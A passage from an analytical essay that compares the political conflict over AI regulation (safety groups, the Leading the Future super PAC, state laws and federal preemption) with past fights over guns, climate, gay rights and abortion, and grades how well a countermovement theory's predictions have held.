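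A defeat helped to make the NRA more political. *Law-Abiding Citizens*, a dissertation on the NRA, traces this gradual shift to the group's failure to block the Gun Control Act of 1968. The super PAC Leading the Future likewise appeared soon after the Senate rejected the moratorium. But the NRA already had members to mobilise, while Leading the Future started with a handful of donors.

Neither side of the AI conflict has steady income from a mass membership. On the safety side, Coefficient Giving has funded research for about a decade, whatever was in the news. Public First's campaign money is less secure because much of it comes from Anthropic, whose priorities or profits could change. Companies on the other side can pay lobbyists every year out of revenue, but Leading the Future depends on occasional large gifts. The gun study implies that whichever side finds regular income will keep its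 organisations when public attention moves elsewhere. This can't be tested yet, because AI has hardly been out of the news since 2022.

The weaker side in the gun conflict grew stronger over time. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, gun control groups had more resources and began learning from their opponents, according to Good Authority's *Two years after Sandy Hook, the gun control movement has new energy*. *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around* measured public attention using thousands of letters to newspaper editors over several decades, and found that gun policy became a lasting public concern because more supporters of regulation took part. Letter writers are not typical citizens, but the finding suggests that repeated shocks can build a constituency that money alone could not.

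AI incidents might have the same effect. However, gun owners fear that the government will take their guns, whereas a law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan takes nothing from ChatGPT users. This may be why the industry has struggled to mobilize its customers politically.

### Climate change

The climate conflict is the closest precedent for an opposition with rich sponsors. In *The Hidden Campaign to Spread Doubt about Climate Science*, Brulle writes that the movement for mandatory emissions limits and the organised opposition to it both began after 1988, when the scientist James Hansen warned Congress about global warming. In 2000 the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap published an analysis of 224 documents that conservative think tanks had circulated in the 1990s. They found three main claims: that the evidence for warming was weak, that warming would be beneficial, and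 that limiting emissions would do more harm than good. Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay on AI made all three kinds of argument, though the resemblance does not make him wrong.

Researchers have argued for years about how much the climate opposition spent. In 2013 the sociologist Brulle calculated that 91 organisations opposed to climate action had a combined income of just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. The Guardian reported that conservative groups spent $1 billion a year fighting climate action, then changed the headline to "up to" $1 billion. In Capital Research Center's *Climate Dollars* (2017), Steven Allen objected that Brulle had counted income rather than spending, and had included all of the groups' activities. One rural electricity cooperative accounted for more than a fifth of the total. Allen estimated that the groups spent at most 5 or 6 per cent of their budgets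 on engaging the public about climate science in 2010.

Allen's employer was on Brulle's list and had received money from Exxon and from foundations linked to the Koch family, but Allen's objection to counting whole budgets is sound. Allen's own figure is too narrow, however, because it covers only work disputing the science, and a group can also fight limits on emissions by other means, such as warning about electricity prices. Brulle had made much the same complaint when another researcher, Matthew Nisbet, counted the total budgets of environmental groups. Nisbet found that these groups had $1.7 billion in revenue in 2009, against $907 million for their opponents.

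Brulle and several colleagues later extended the count. According to the Climate Social Science Network's *Obstructing action* (2021), the opposition's funding rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018. It also reports that 74 per cent of contributions came from unidentified sources, and better accounting cannot identify all of them.

The same dispute has begun over AI. The $1 billion figure that David Sacks cited in criticizing AI safety includes technical research as well as advocacy, while Campaign Legal Center's $180 million figure for the industry covers only political donations, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

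Climate politics also suggests that an opposition may scale back when it feels safe. The Institute at Brown for Environment and Society (2019) reports that many coalitions against climate action disbanded after Republicans won the House in 2010, because the threat of legislation was over. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, lobbied more after Donald Trump returned to office, perhaps because states were still passing AI laws.

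Climate scientists have measured global warming and agree on its main cause, but AI researchers disagree widely about whether advanced systems could cause human extinction. A person can doubt that AI poses this risk without rejecting established findings. Critics who treat accelerationists as the new climate deniers therefore assume a scientific agreement that does not exist for AI.

### Gay rights

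By the end of 1975, more than two dozen American cities and counties had banned discrimination against gay people. In 1977 the singer Anita Bryant formed a group to repeal such a law in Dade County, Florida. Voters repealed it, and Bryant helped similar campaigns elsewhere.

Fetner's *Working Anita Bryant* compares 58 documents that gay and lesbian groups produced in the six years before Bryant's campaign began in 1977 with 70 from the five years after. It records whether each document divided the world into "us" and "them", whether its tone was educational or angry, and how it justified its demands. Before the campaign, the groups mostly explained discrimination patiently and appealed to equality. A typical New York flyer from 1971 warned that landlords and employers could discriminate but named none of them. After the campaign began, the groups wrote angrily about a threatened minority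 and named Bryant as the threat, even in New York, where she was not campaigning.

The change appeared only in documents about gay rights laws, the subject Bryant had chosen. Documents about police harassment were angry throughout, and those about television and film stayed friendly. There were only 29 documents on those two subjects, so Fetner could have missed a small change. But internal memos support the main finding. The National Gay Task Force told other groups that Bryant was "really the perfect opponent", because her fame guaranteed news coverage and her campaign demonstrated the prejudice they were trying to prove. Better publicity did not bring quick success, and New York did not pass its gay rights law until 1986.

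In a later book, Fetner argued that the religious right also set much of the gay movement's agenda, because activists had to answer each new attack. Similarly, AI safety advocates spent much of 2025 defending the states' right to pass AI laws. Leading the Future also gave them a specific opponent, with known backers and a budget. The 2023 letters had warned about a technology, but by 2026 Public First was presenting itself as fighting "Big Tech".

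This is only suggestive, because safety advocates also had other reasons to change what they said. Researchers could learn more from a study like Fetner's, comparing the groups' newsletters before and after August 2025 on state laws, which the super PAC attacked, and on research funding, which it did not. If the language became more hostile only on state laws, the super PAC would be a likely cause.

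Publicity also helps AI safety less than it helped gay activists in 1977, whom newspapers and politicians had mostly ignored. The risk of extinction from AI was front-page news before the industry built its campaign organisations.

### What sets AI apart

**The AI industry funds both sides.** Anthropic has helped to pay for Public First, on the safety side, while OpenAI's president has helped to pay for Leading the Future, on the accelerationist side. Climate politics had a weaker version of this split. BP and ConocoPhillips joined a coalition that supported a cap on emissions, then left in 2010. The theory that threatened businesses all take the same side does not explain the AI case well. Funding from the AI industry is also a poor guide to which side an organisation is on.

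The harm that most worries AI safety advocates has not happened, whereas people on both sides of the gun conflict can count deaths, even if they disagree about the remedy. AI safety advocates have to argue from forecasts and from smaller incidents, such as the break-ins of summer 2026. Those incidents were unusual critical events because they changed the positions of officials and companies even though neither movement had won or lost anything. Such events are easy to overlook when using a theory built mainly around political victories and defeats.

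AI also changes faster than movements can adapt. Technology has changed the abortion conflict too, but medication took about twenty years to account for more than half of American abortions, which it did by 2020. In AI politics, officials who had opposed oversight began drafting an order within weeks of seeing Mythos. A compromise on AI may become outdated while the two sides are still fighting over it.

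The political parties have not fully taken sides on AI. Abortion shows how slowly parties can divide over an issue. In 1972, 68 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats told Gallup that abortion should be a matter for a woman and her doctor. Nixon's strategists were already using the issue to attract Catholic Democrats. Yet Greenhouse and Siegel report that the parties in Congress began to vote differently only around 1979, and their voters did not clearly separate until the late 1980s. In 2026 many Democrats campaigned against technology companies, but Republican voters disliked data centres too, and the main bill in the House had sponsors from both parties. If AI follows the same course, members of Congress will divide along party lines before voters do.

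### Which predictions have held?

The theory makes seven predictions about AI, and most have held only in part:

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opposition grows after safety gains | Partly held: founders organised as SB 1047 advanced, but e/acc came before any policy gain |
| Threatened people join and appeal to large values | Partly held: the campaign invoked freedom and China, but most start-ups that fought SB 1047 had no duties under it |
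| Opposition expands when allies appear | Partly held: its demands grew under Trump, but it first organised without him |
| Partial gains keep the conflict going | Held: SB 1047's sponsors came back with SB 53, and preemption's supporters tried again after each defeat |
| Critical events set off activity in both camps | Partly held: both built super PAC networks within five months of the Senate vote, but AI lobbying had been growing since 2023 |
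| The loser changes venue and its opponent follows | Partly held: this happened after Congress rejected preemption, but accelerationists first went to Congress after a win in California |
| Each side copies the other | Held for one side: Public First answered Leading the Future, which had copied the cryptocurrency industry |

A prediction can easily be graded "partly held" because the theory does not specify how large a response should be or how soon it should come. The theory failed most clearly in predicting that accelerationists would copy their opponents. Its prediction about partial gains has held up best, but this is weak support for the theory because ordinary lobbyists would also try again after a narrow defeat.

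### Choosing an analogy

People often pick a historical comparison because they like its lesson. In 2010 a federal judge hearing a challenge to California's ban on same-sex marriage, with *Roe* in mind, asked whether the real danger for the couples was that they might win. When the Supreme Court took up same-sex marriage in 2015, the dissenting justices cited *Roe*, but neither the couples' lawyers nor the majority did (Franklin 2016). The Court ruled for the couples, and no opposition on the scale of the anti-abortion movement followed.

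The same history can also support opposite advice. Two weeks before *Dobbs*, Meyer (2022) told gun control activists to take encouragement from a movement that was winning after a very long struggle, in *What the gun control movement can learn from the antiabortion movement*. An AI safety advocate who prefers modest disclosure laws can cite the reaction to *Roe*, while one who wants a ban on superintelligence can cite the half-century of persistence that overturned *Roe*. Accelerationists prefer the example of nuclear power, which Andreessen says excessive caution held back.

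A comparison is safer when it is limited to one feature. Climate politics can show how donors hide their names, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The choice of cases also creates a bias. Sociologists study abortion and guns because those conflicts lasted, and pay less attention to disputes in which the opposition soon gave up, as it did over smoking in public. Comparing AI with four famous conflicts therefore overstates the chance that the fight over AI will go on for decades.
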